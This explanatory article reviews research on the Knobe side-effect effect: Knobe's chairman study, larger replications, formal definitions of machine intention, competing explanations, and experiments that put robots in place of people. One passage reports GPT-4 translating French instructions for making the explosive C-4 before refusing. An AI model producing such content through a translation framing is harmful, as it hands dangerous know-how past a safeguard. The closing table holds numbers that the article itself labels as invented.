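# Intention and blame attributed to robots and AI systems for harmful side effects

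## What the side-effect effect is and how it is measured

The side-effect effect, or Knobe effect, is a pattern in how people judge actions. When someone foresees that an action will have a side effect, does not care about it, and acts anyway, most people say the side effect was intentional if it is bad and unintentional if it is good. Philosophers and psychologists have studied the pattern since 2003, mostly with vignettes, short written stories whose details differ between groups of participants. More recent experiments take their plots and questions from these studies but put a robot or an AI system in the story, to find out whether people attribute intention and blame to a machine as they do to a person.

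### The chairman story

The original experiment was small. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, recruited 78 people who were spending time in a public park in Manhattan and gave each of them one of two stories. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The company starts the program and, sure enough, it harms the environment. The help version swaps "harm" for "help". (The vice-president's "but" also becomes "and", a small change that Knobe does not remark on.)

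Participants answered yes or no to whether the chairman had intentionally harmed or helped the environment, and rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise he deserved. In the harm version, 82% said he acted intentionally, compared with 23% in the help version.

Philosophers had disagreed about whether it is ever right to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele had argued that it never is, and Michael Bratman that it sometimes is. In 1997, Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to produce it. After the chairman experiment, Knobe thought that conclusion too hasty, because whether people call a side effect intentional depends on what the side effect is. He also allowed that people might be mistaken when they call side effects intentional.

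To test whether the result depended on how people think about corporations and pollution, Knobe ran a military version with 42 more park visitors. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, knowing that the move will take the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire (or, in the help version, out of it) and not caring whether it does. In the harm version, 77% said that he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while 30% in the help version said that he intentionally took them out of it.

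Across the two experiments, the average blame for harm was 4.8 and the average praise for help was 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to say the side effect was brought about intentionally (a correlation of .53). Knobe suggested that people may call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones because they blame people for harm more than they praise them for help. A correlation cannot show which judgment causes the other, and researchers have since proposed many competing explanations.

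### How large the gap is

The simplest measure of the effect is the percentage of people who call the harm intentional minus the percentage who call the help intentional. The difference is 59 percentage points (82 − 23) in Knobe's chairman story and 47 in the lieutenant story. Both percentages matter because the gap can shrink either when fewer people call the harm intentional or when more people call the help intentional. In a story about a robot, those would be very different findings.

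The 59-point gap is a rough estimate because the study had only 78 participants. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) gives a much better estimate, from a German household survey that presented a slightly shortened chairman story to a random sample of the population. Among the 2,295 respondents, 90.5% of those who read the harm version said that the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% of those who read the help version. The gap is 83 points (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 85.2).

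Nearly all earlier studies of the same story found a smaller gap, and it is not clear why. Those studies used convenience samples (students, club members, people in parks), and many were so small that their confidence intervals overlap with the German ones. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also leave open the possibility that cultures differ. Because there is no fixed human figure, an experiment comparing a robot with the chairman needs its own human version of the story, read by people from the same pool.

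In the German data, the gap was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives and about 11 points larger among people in managerial positions. There was weak evidence of a slightly larger gap among women than men, and personality traits made no detectable difference to judgments of intention. At one extreme, the statistical model predicts that 71% of first-generation immigrant men with young children and a religious affiliation would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional. At the other extreme, it predicts 97% and 1% for native-born women in management without a religious affiliation. These analyses were exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the sample has few people in such narrow groups, so later studies would need to check these differences.

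Rasouli Manesh (2025), in *Examining the reliability of Knobe effect*, wrote sixteen stories to test for the effect and concluded that it appeared in none of them. Each story was given to a separate group of 26 Iranian university students, 416 in all. In every story, a colonel at the front picks one battle plan over another in order to survive, to die, to save his comrades or to kill the enemy. As a side effect, either he or his comrades win a medal of honor or lose their good name.

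The statistics do not support such a strong conclusion. The test showed only that the students' answers differed from Knobe's percentages, which came from visitors to a Manhattan park. It did not compare the students' answers about harm with their answers about help. In the printed counts, students called the side effect intentional in 105 of 208 answers about harm (50%) and 73 of 208 about help (35%). This 15-point gap is in the same direction as Knobe's and is larger than chance would readily produce. The sixteen stories form eight pairs that differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. In seven pairs, students called the bad side effect intentional more often than the good one, and the eighth was a tie.

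With 26 people per story, however, the margin of error on the difference within one pair is roughly 27 points, so a gap of 15 points would usually go undetected, while a gap as large as the German one would have been obvious. The effect was therefore much weaker in these stories than in the chairman story, but probably not absent. These results can't show whether Iran had anything to do with that, because the plot changed along with the country. A medal or a lost reputation is very different from environmental damage, and in half the stories it affects the colonel himself. Giving the same students the original chairman story would help separate the influence of the country from that of the plot.

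### Goals, means, side effects, risks and accidents

The chairman's pollution is a foreseen side effect, and the experiment works only if readers see it as one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) treats intention in AI systems mathematically and uses examples to distinguish foreseen side effects from related concepts.

A goal is what the agent acts to achieve. If Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, the money is his goal. A means is a step the agent takes because it leads to the goal, as when a robot whose task is to fetch coffee operates the espresso machine. A foreseen side effect is a result the agent expects and acts despite, but which is neither the goal nor a means to it. For example, Bob knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which does nothing for his insurance claim.

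With a risk, the agent knows that harm may happen but not that it will. For example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who is certain to die without surgery but is unlikely to survive it, and the patient dies. An accident is a result that the agent did not foresee. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Few would say that Louis killed his uncle intentionally, even though he wanted him dead and caused his death.

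Readers can easily interpret a side effect in a story about a machine as an accident or a means. If they doubt that a robot could have known about the pollution, they are judging an accident, and if they suspect that the polluting process makes the program profitable, they are judging a means. In either case, their answers no longer concern a side effect in Knobe's sense, even if the question uses his exact wording.

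### Intention, blame, wrongness and guilty mind

Experiments in this field ask several questions that sound alike. An intentionality judgment is the answer to whether the agent brought the result about intentionally. Blame is a rating of how much fault the agent deserves. The two tend to go together, but the German survey shows how far they can separate. The 110 respondents who said that the chairman had *not* harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, a little above the midpoint. Those who said that he had gave him 5.3. So when participants deny that a robot harmed someone intentionally, it does not follow that they let the robot off. (Knobe's scale started at 0 and the German one at 1, so the averages from the two studies are not directly comparable.)

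Wrongness is a rating of the action, so someone can think that what a toddler did was wrong without blaming the toddler much, and many people may feel something similar about a machine. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two replications, one with students in Hong Kong and one with Americans online, of the finding that people judge an action more moral when it produces harm as a by-product than when it produces the harm directly. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation. Most readers of the chairman story make no such allowance for a by-product when they are asked about intention instead of wrongness.

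Mens rea is the law's term for a guilty state of mind. Its grades include intent, knowledge and recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial risk of harm and acting anyway. The chairman knew about the harm, and Knobe's participants had to decide whether he also intended it. Negligence requires no mental state, only a comparison with what a reasonable actor would have done. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes that some lawyers favor negligence for harms by algorithms for that reason, but objects that relying on it leaves gaps. For instance, competition law often forbids conduct that aims to drive rivals out of business, and nobody can enforce such a rule against an algorithm without considering the algorithm's purpose.

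Courts cannot observe a defendant's intent directly, so they infer it from patterns of conduct. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes the same approach for AI. The paper treats a system's objective function, the quantity engineers set the system to maximize, as more direct evidence of purpose than a company's policies.

A yes/no question about intention is cruder than these legal grades. Someone who thinks the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not on purpose cannot express that view, and may answer "yes" to avoid seeming to excuse him. Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul (2016), in *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?*, consider a general form of this objection, that participants' answers do not accurately reflect what they think.

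A "yes" is also harder to interpret when the question is about a machine. People readily explain a thing's behavior by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, a habit that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. A player might say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, and correctly predict its next move on that basis, without any view on whether the program has a mind. If a participant agrees that a robot intentionally harmed the environment, their "yes" doesn't show whether they are attributing a real intention to the robot or just talking in this way.

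### Formal definitions of intention

Ward and colleagues try to define machine intentions precisely enough to test for them. Their basic idea is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns a garage to collect insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to burn the garage if the insurers were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed some other way.

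Put more exactly, let *U* be the agent's utility (a number for how good things are by the agent's own standard), π the policy it follows, π′ an alternative policy, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if, for some alternative,

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* held at the values it takes under π],

and if no smaller set than *Y* would do. E stands for the expected value. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome. The demand for the smallest set keeps side effects out. Without it one could bundle Alice's car with the insurance money and call the whole bundle intended.

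This version needs access to the agent's beliefs and utility, which nobody has for most AI systems. Ward and colleagues therefore add a second version based on behavior, which fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the system acts differently. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which an AI agent is supposed to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to collect the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it did intend to collect the coin.

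*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the definition behavioral rather than mentalistic, and it is similar to the intentional stance. The definition is also broad, since any system that adapts when someone guarantees an outcome may count as having intentions, though Ward and colleagues consider the label more apt the better the system can be modeled as a rational agent. The test can also give wrong results. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues point out that the added sentence may instead have revealed to the model what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

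The definition captures direct intent, which covers goals and means but not side effects, however certain they are. Similarly, in Cohen and Levesque's older formal account from 1990, summarized in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), agents need not intend all the side effects they expect.

Lawyers have a wider notion, indirect or oblique intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what an agent directly intends. Hal Ashton, whose criteria for intent in algorithms Ward and colleagues build on, gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths don't help the insurance claim, but the bomber indirectly intends them. In an older example from Jeremy Bentham, retold in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a hunter shoots at a deer knowing that he is likely to hit King William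 II as well. "Likely" is much weaker than "almost certain", and the choice of threshold matters for a machine that assigns probabilities to outcomes.

Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, and they explicitly distinguish this from intentional action, which is what Knobe asked about. This complicates any comparison with the chairman results. The formal definition need not contradict the 82%, because the chairman could have harmed the environment intentionally without starting the program in order to harm it.

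### A machine that gives pollution no weight

A hypothetical machine runs a factory and maximizes *U* = 1 × profit + 0 × pollution. It can start a new program, which brings 10 units of profit and 10 of pollution, or do nothing, which brings neither. It starts the program because *U* is then 10 rather than 0.

By this test, the machine intended the profit but not the pollution. If pollution is held at 10 and the machine does nothing, *U* is 0, so doing nothing is still worse. If profit is held at 10 instead, *U* is 10, and doing nothing is just as good. Holding both at 10 also gives a *U* of 10, but holding profit alone is enough, so pollution still doesn't count as intended. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a causal path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Here, no path leads from pollution to *U*.

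However, the zero in the formula does not guarantee that verdict. Suppose the pollution ruins a neighboring fishery, whose customers then come to the factory and account for all the extra profit. Pollution still has a weight of zero, but it now affects *U* through profit. If the pollution were going to happen anyway, the machine could do nothing and still gain the customers, so by the formal definition it intends the pollution as a means.

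Under indirect intent, whether the machine in the original case intends the pollution depends on what it predicts. A machine that "gives pollution no weight" may still predict pollution with near certainty, and then it indirectly intends the pollution. The same description also fits a machine whose model of the world does not include pollution. That machine cannot foresee the pollution, so for the machine the result is an accident, regardless of what its designers knew.

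Now replace the pollution with a cleaner river, also foreseen and also with a weight of zero. Neither definition takes any notice of whether a result is good or bad, so neither changes its answer. Most people do change theirs when the agent is the chairman:

| | Bad side effect | Good side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | not intended | not intended |
| Indirect intent (result foreseen as near certain) | intended | intended |
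| People who say the chairman acted intentionally | 82% in Manhattan, 90.5% in Germany | 23% in Manhattan, 7.5% in Germany |

Most people's judgments fit the definition of direct intent when the side effect is good and indirect intent when it is bad. A definition that ignores whether the side effect is good or bad could not fit both judgments. If people judged the machine as they judge the chairman, between 80% and 90% would say that it polluted intentionally, and at most about a quarter would say that it cleaned the river intentionally.

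That forecast assumes that people interpret a zero in an objective function the way they interpret the chairman's statement that he doesn't care. A machine makes no such statement unless the story includes one, so experimenters who have written robot versions have had to decide what, if anything, the robot should say.

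## What explanations of the effect predict for machines

Predictions about a robot in the chairman's place depend on what causes the side-effect effect. If people call the pollution intentional simply because it is bad, it should make little difference whether the robot says it doesn't care. If they are reacting to the chairman's indifference, they should judge a robot differently when it seems to have no attitudes. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed many explanations, and none accounts for all the data. They had human agents in mind, so the predictions for robots are inferences from their explanations.

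### Moral judgment as part of the concept

In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues that moral judgment is part of people's basic ability to make sense of actions. On this view, people consider from the start whether the result is good or bad, rather than first working out what was in the chairman's mind and then letting their disapproval distort the answer. Hindriks calls this the moral valence explanation and prefers one based on how agents respond to reasons.

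The best evidence for this explanation is how widely moral judgment seems to matter. The gap between harm and help appears among Hindi speakers and four-year-olds. People who disagree about the morality of harming the environment also disagree about whether the chairman did so intentionally. Similar results appear for judgments about things other than intention, such as causation. In one story, a philosophy department lets its administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but tells professors to buy their own. An assistant and a professor both take pens, and later the receptionist has none when she needs to write down an important message. Most people say the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

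The pen story matters for robots because a thing doesn't need a mind to cause something. If moral judgment affects even judgments of causation, it should also affect judgments about a machine, and the gap should remain. But readers have to believe that the robot foresaw the pollution. Pettit and Knobe point out in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment* that morality makes little difference when an agent has no idea what will happen, because almost everyone then calls the result unintentional.

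This explanation leaves blame open. People could consistently say that a robot polluted a river intentionally and still not blame it much.

### The attitude an agent should have

Pettit and Knobe also suggest why badness would matter. People might call room-temperature coffee cold and room-temperature beer warm, because coffee should be hot and beer should be cold. They may judge attitudes in the same way, by placing an agent's attitude to a result on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favor and comparing it with a default, roughly the attitude the agent should have. Anyone should be at least a little opposed to harming the environment, so the chairman's indifference is more favorable than the default and the harm counts as intentional. Anyone should be a little in favor of helping it, so the same indifference is less favorable than the default and the help does not count as intentional.

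If this is right, the effect should also appear with words other than "intentionally", and it does. When 37 students rated from 1 to 7 whether the chairman "decided" to bring about the side effect, the average was 4.6 for harm and 2.7 for help. With "opposed", the pattern should reverse. Another 56 students read about a chief executive who rejects a policy only because it would reduce profits. They were more willing to say he was opposed to helping the environment (3.4) than opposed to harming it (2.3).

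One of Pettit and Knobe's own results does not fit their hypothesis, however. A man presses random keys on a bomb's keypad, knowing that he has a one in ten million chance of hitting the right code, which detonates the bomb in one story and defuses it in the other. Students agreed more that he "intended" to detonate the bomb (5.6) than that he "intended" to defuse it (3.8), even though they thought he wanted the result equally in both. A default for attitudes can't explain that difference. Pettit and Knobe expected someone to refute their hypothesis eventually, probably by showing that the effect was even wider.

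For a robot to produce the effect in this way, people must place its attitude on the scale and have some idea of where that attitude should be. Having no attitude to pollution is not quite the same as being indifferent to it. Readers who treat the robot as indifferent put it where the chairman is, and the gap remains. Readers who think a robot can't have attitudes have nothing to compare with the default. Even an indifferent robot might not seem to fall short if nobody expects factory robots to care about rivers, just as people have no particular reason to call an unidentified liquid at room temperature warm or cold.

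Pettit and Knobe also recommend comparing the ratings for harm and help with each other instead of checking which side of the midpoint they fall on. This is good advice for robot studies because people may be reluctant to say that a machine does anything intentionally. That reluctance would lower both ratings, perhaps below the midpoint, without closing the gap between them.

### What breaking a norm reveals

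Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, argue that the side-effect effect is a sensible inference, because breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than following one. They give the example of a speaker who wears a black gown at a graduation ceremony, which reveals nothing about their taste in clothes because the occasion requires it. Someone who wears the same gown in a café must have a reason of their own. Similarly, a chairman who helps the environment is doing what he ought to do anyway, so people learn little about him. One who knowingly harms it must want the profit enough to override a good reason not to, and people use this information when they judge his intention.

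To separate breaking a norm from doing harm, Uttich and Lombrozo wrote a story in which a chairman approves a program that has a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. The industry standard allows either a 5% risk or a 45% risk, so the same decision breaks the standard in one version and meets it in the other. In a replication with 431 people, the average rating for "intentionally" was 4.96 out of 7 when the chairman broke the standard and 4.42 when he met it, a real but small difference. Across Uttich and Lombrozo's stories, the effect also extended to conventions with no moral content, such as what color a product should be.

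They also asked 96 students to judge a character named Bob while playing the part of an assistant to either a superhero or a supervillain. Bob carries out a plan that will harm or help the public as a side effect, and he doesn't care which. When Bob worked for the superhero, students rated harm as more intentional than help. When he worked for the supervillain, whose henchmen are supposed to do evil, they rated help as slightly more intentional, even though they themselves still thought the harm was bad. Each version had only eight students, and they were answering in character, so the result is suggestive at best.

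Later evidence is mixed. Papadopoulos and Hayes (2018), in *What matters when judging intentionality*, varied norms separately from whether the result was good or bad, and found that norms affected judgments of intention in both cases. Papadopoulos (2024) described some agents as having a psychiatric diagnosis, to change which norms participants would apply to them, but judgments of intention did not change accordingly. The second design is closer to a robot experiment because it varies the agent rather than the norm itself.

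Uttich and Lombrozo hold that a norm matters only if it applies to the agent, since otherwise the agent has no reason to comply. People may think that a pollution limit applies to the company that runs a robot and not to the robot. Breaking the limit would then reveal something about the company, and there should be little or no gap for the robot. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe a variant, due to the philosopher Richard Holton, that depends instead on whether the agent knows the norm. It predicts a larger gap for a robot programmed with the limit than for one with no information about it. Experimenters could test this by giving a robot the 5% and 45% standards. If people's answers depend only on how bad the damage is, they should be the same for both standards.

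In a related proposal, Chandra Sripada and Sara Konrath suggest that people automatically infer the chairman's underlying character, and that this inference drives their answers. Shepard reanalyzed the evidence and found that moral and other normative judgments still played a significant role. To the extent that inferences about character matter, the gap should be smaller for a machine that people think has no character.

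### Emotion and how common the behavior is

Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) argue in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* that people's judgments of intention have different causes for harm and for help. The more a harm upsets people, the more intentional they think it was. Their judgments about help depend mainly on how common they think such behavior is, and the rarer it seems, the less intentional they judge it to be.

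Emotion alone could not explain the results, because people rated a neutral side effect as more intentional than a good one, although the neutral one moved them much less. In a further experiment, participants judged stories in a brain scanner and afterwards rated how they felt about each outcome and how common the behavior was. Feelings predicted intention ratings only for harmful side effects, while commonness predicted them only for helpful ones. For harmful side effects, more activity in the amygdala, a brain region often linked to emotion, was associated with worse feelings and higher intention ratings.

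Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017), in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, found no evidence that anger plays a role. Among people who read the chairman's harm story, those more prone to anger gave slightly lower intention ratings. In a second study, 238 participants wrote about either something that had made them extremely angry or grocery shopping, and the gap was about the same in both groups. A third study compared angry, amused and neutral participants and again found no difference in judgments of intention. Díaz and colleagues also criticize the scanner study, arguing that its question about feelings may have picked up an unemotional evaluation of the harm and that the amygdala is active in many situations that are not emotional. Knobe cites another study in which patients whose brain damage severely reduces their emotional responses all said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

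This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on anger, but it does not rule out every emotion. The anger was also mild. In the second study, the angry group's median rating of their anger at the end of the survey was 1 on a scale from 0 to 8. Being angry about something in one's own life is also different from being angry with the chairman. Díaz and colleagues think people may still have an unemotional desire to blame him.

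In *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025) found that people who answered more slowly, or who preferred analytical thinking, rated harmful side effects as less intentional. They found no such relationship for helpful side effects. This fits a quick reaction to harm that weakens with reflection, though the reaction need not be emotional.

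If emotion does contribute, the prediction for robots depends on what upsets people. If the damage upsets them, harm ratings should stay high, because a poisoned river is just as upsetting when a robot poisons it. If the chairman's callousness upsets them, their reaction should be weaker when the robot doesn't seem callous. In the help case, the prediction depends on how often people think robots benefit the environment by accident, and most people have little idea. If they assume it is rare, they should deny that the help was intentional, as they do with the chairman. If they assume that whatever a machine does is routine, they may be more willing to call the help intentional, which would narrow the gap between harm and help ratings.

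### Saying "intentionally" in order to condemn

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed in 2004 that people call the harm intentional only to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. If that is right, the effect should disappear once people have another way to condemn him.

In 2021, Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood asked readers of the harm story whether they agreed that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but that he did so knowingly, is morally responsible and should be blamed. These readers agreed about as much as readers of the help story agreed that he had not helped intentionally. The words after "but" seemed to cancel any suggestion that he was blameless. However, the statement combines several claims, and people may have accepted all of it because they agreed with the part about blame.

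Experiments in 2022 let people blame the chairman without saying that he had acted intentionally. When 67 people ranked four combinations of intention and blame, 52% put "intentional and blameworthy" first and 21% chose "not intentional but blameworthy". In another experiment, 54 people rated the chairman's responsibility before his intention. They still agreed that he had acted intentionally, and none accepted the statement about blame while rejecting the one about intention. The German survey shows that some people do make this distinction, but they are a small minority. So the effect seems to persist when people can condemn the chairman in other ways.

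Oddly, half of the 50 people who rated all four combinations agreed both with a statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and with one that he did not. One possible reason is that "intentionally" has a narrow sense, which requires wanting the result, and a broad sense, which requires only knowing about it. This is close to the distinction between direct and indirect intent. It could also complicate robot studies, because if the narrow sense comes to mind more readily when the agent is a machine, fewer people will say "intentionally", even if they think the robot knew as much as the chairman did.

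If a wish to condemn partly explains the effect, that wish should be weaker when condemning the agent seems pointless. Fewer people would then say that a robot did harm intentionally, and fewer still if the story lets them blame an owner or programmer first.

### Companies as a test case

Companies are a useful comparison for machines because they don't have minds of their own in the way that people do. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced the chairman with a board, which replies that it doesn't care at all about the environment. They asked 65 people to rate from 0 to 8 whether the board had acted intentionally, and counted 5 or more as a yes. 97% said that the board harmed the environment intentionally, and 21% said that it helped intentionally. A separate group of 75 people gave the board an average of 7.2 for blame and 3.5 for praise.

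Those participants may have been judging the individuals on the board. Michael and Szigeti therefore removed the remark about not caring and added that every member had personally opposed the program and tried to stop it. Still, 76% of readers said the board harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 23% who said it helped intentionally in the help case. In a version with 411 participants and three named board members, people gave the board about as much blame or praise when its members had opposed the program as when they had supported it. The members themselves got somewhat less blame or praise if they had opposed it. Ratings of the members' intentions did not fully explain the gap in ratings of the board.

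The last experiment also removed the board. A company called ACME Inc. starts a program after "data suggested" that the program would increase profits and harm (or help) the environment. Among 206 participants, 87% said that ACME harmed the environment intentionally, and 44% said that it helped intentionally. For the harm, 91% thought ACME deserved blame, and for the help, 44% thought it deserved praise.

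The gap in intention is 43 points for ACME, compared with 76 for the board that said it didn't care. Most of the difference comes from the good side effect, because the figure for help more than doubled while the figure for harm fell by only 10 points. Saying "we don't care" may mainly stop people from giving an agent credit for help, and do less to make harm seem intentional. But the agent changed along with the wording, so the wording may not explain the difference.

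These results show that the effect does not require a single human agent or an explicit statement of indifference, which makes it more plausible that a silent robot could produce it too. But a company is made up of people who can read the data and could have cared about the environment, and Michael and Szigeti did not ask what participants thought of ACME's employees. With a robot, the only people who might have cared are its designers and owners, and readers can blame them separately. The public also already expects companies to limit pollution, so the explanations based on norms and default attitudes can predict an effect for ACME without predicting one for a robot. The experiments did not include an individual human agent, so they can't show whether people judge companies more or less harshly than individuals.

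### Where the predictions differ

The most informative robot story would be one in which the robot clearly foresees the harm but has no stated attitude toward it. If badness alone drives the effect, the gap should be about as large as for a person in the same story. If the effect needs an attitude such as not caring, the gap should be smaller for the robot, because readers can more easily imagine an indifferent person than an indifferent machine. The human version has to use the same wording, since removing descriptions of mental states may change judgments of people too. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, removing them reversed the gap for both robots and humans, which none of these explanations readily predicts. The robot's appearance may also matter, since *You Did That on Purpose!* (Kegel and Ghanem, 2024) found the effect for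 an android but not for a less human-like robot.

Blame can help distinguish between the explanations. If people call a robot's harm intentional but hardly blame the robot, they are probably not using the word "intentionally" to condemn it. If attributions of intention and blame fall together, the explanation that people use the word to condemn becomes more plausible, though the other explanations could also account for this pattern. But blame is a less direct test because it depends heavily on how bad the outcome is, as Kupfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Mental states*. Serious damage could therefore lead people to blame a robot even if they think it intended nothing.

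| Explanation | Inferred prediction for intention | Inferred prediction for blame |
|---|---|---|
| Badness is part of the concept (Knobe) | Gap survives if the robot foresaw the result | Open; could be low even if the harm seems intentional |
| Indifference is compared with a default (Pettit and Knobe) | Gap shrinks if people see no attitude in the robot, or expect none | Low if nobody expects the robot to care |
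| Breaking a norm reveals a state of mind (Uttich and Lombrozo) | Gap shrinks if the norm does not apply to the robot | Low if the norm binds only the company |
| Emotion for harm, commonness for help (Ngo and colleagues) | Harm ratings stay high if the damage itself upsets people; help ratings depend on how common the behavior seems | Higher the more upset people are |
| "Intentionally" expresses condemnation (Adams and Steadman) | Gap shrinks if blaming a robot seems pointless or people can blame someone else | Falls together with intention |

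## Paired stories of harm and help with robots

The most direct way to test whether people judge a robot as they judge the chairman is to tell one story in four versions, with a human or a robot as the agent and a harmful or helpful side effect. Experiments of this kind seem to disagree. One paper reports the side-effect effect for a robot. Another reports no effect on judgments of a robot's intentions and then, after a change of wording, a reversed effect for both robots and humans. However, the experiments used different robots, and the stories did not always describe what the agent was thinking.

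### How people judge ordinary robot behavior

If people are generally reluctant to say that machines do anything intentionally, they could rate both the harm and help stories at the bottom of the scale, which would hide any difference between the two ratings.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, provide a baseline from everyday behavior. They showed 90 university students pictures and one-line descriptions of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a person for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Four behaviors were desirable: Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, gets a tip from the dinner guests and is happy to be in the kitchen. Four were undesirable: Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner, burns the cake, breaks a glass and is frustrated over cooking.

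On a seven-point scale, the average rating for "intentional" was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. So these students were not generally reluctant to use the word about a machine, at least one with a head and arms.

Both groups also rated the good behaviors as far more intentional than the bad ones, the opposite of the pattern in the chairman case. The choice of behaviors probably explains this. Burning a cake and breaking a glass are accidents, frustration is a mood, and only the lie is plainly deliberate. When students rated how plausible it was that a conscious goal caused the lie, the averages were 5.8 for the person and 5.4 for the robot, compared with 1.4 and 2.3 for the burnt cake. The experiment doesn't contradict the side-effect effect, because none of the behaviors is a foreseen side effect. It does show that when a description leaves out what the agent knew, people assume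 that the good behaviors were intended and most of the bad ones were not.

Participants rated the good behaviors as slightly more intentional for the person (5.40) than for the robot (5.00). For the bad behaviors, the published averages imply ratings of about 2.9 for the person and 3.3 for the robot, a difference that chance could explain (p = .067). The paper is inconsistent about individual bad behaviors. Its results section lists three as less intentional for the robot, but its discussion section lists three as more intentional. The averages and the ratings of goals as a cause both fit the discussion section.

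Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see humanoid robots as more malevolent than humans and less inclined to help. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a story about a robot burning a cake. A more modest explanation is that people find it harder to imagine a machine having an accident, because they assume it does whatever someone set it to do. The students were slightly less willing to attribute the robot's broken glass to an uncontrollable event (3.9, against 4.6 for the person), which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

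Two further results bear on the stories about side effects. Students rated the robot as having much less control over the lie than the person, perhaps because they assumed someone had programmed it to lie, although nobody asked them about this. In five of the eight cases, they were also less willing to explain the robot's behavior by its disposition than the person's behavior by theirs. The Swedish word for "disposition" can also mean a personality trait, so they may just have been reluctant to attribute a personality to a robot. If the side-effect effect depends on what people infer about an agent's character, that reluctance should weaken the effect for robots.

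### A person, a humanoid and an android

Kegel and Ghanem compared a human, a humanoid robot and an android. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape but is visibly a machine, while an android is built to pass for a person, usually with artificial skin and hair. According to Kegel's 2025 dissertation, *Moral Machines*, the study was set in an office and examined how people in a workplace would judge a robot whose decisions have side effects.

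As usual, people judged the human's harmful side effects to be more intentional than the helpful ones. They judged the android the same way, but not the humanoid. Kegel and Ghanem conclude that this effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

That reading is natural, but comparing two robots gives only weak evidence of a trend. Besides looking more like a person, an android may seem more advanced, more expensive or creepier than a humanoid, and any of these differences could affect what people think it understands. Separating these effects from that of human-likeness would require testing several robots at each level of human-likeness. It would also help to ask participants whether they thought the robot had foreseen the side effect, since they may have thought the humanoid caused the harm by accident.

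Kegel and Ghanem also checked whether existing explanations of the effect could account for the android result. They used a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing influences another through a third. For example, if people call harm intentional because it upsets them, then harmful side effects should upset people more than helpful ones, people who are more upset should give higher intention ratings, and the gap in ratings between harm and help should shrink once the analysis accounts for how upset people are. None of the explanations they tested mediated the effect for the android.

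People may judge androids by a process that existing theories miss, but a mediation analysis can easily fail to detect a real influence. A questionnaire may measure feelings or attitudes too crudely, and detecting an indirect influence takes more participants than detecting a direct one. The case for treating the android as special would be stronger if the same measurements explained the gap for the human. Even then the evidence would be correlational, because the researchers measured these reactions rather than causing them.

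### When a difference in significance is not a difference

Finding an effect for the android but none for the humanoid does not prove that people judge the two robots differently. "No effect" usually means only that the gap was not statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced a gap of that size. Two gaps can be nearly the same size even if only one is significant.

The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe two imaginary experiments in which 50 people read each version of the story and rate intention from 1 to 7. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8.

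| Invented results | Harm | Help | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A: android | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | .03 |
| Experiment A: humanoid | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | .10 |
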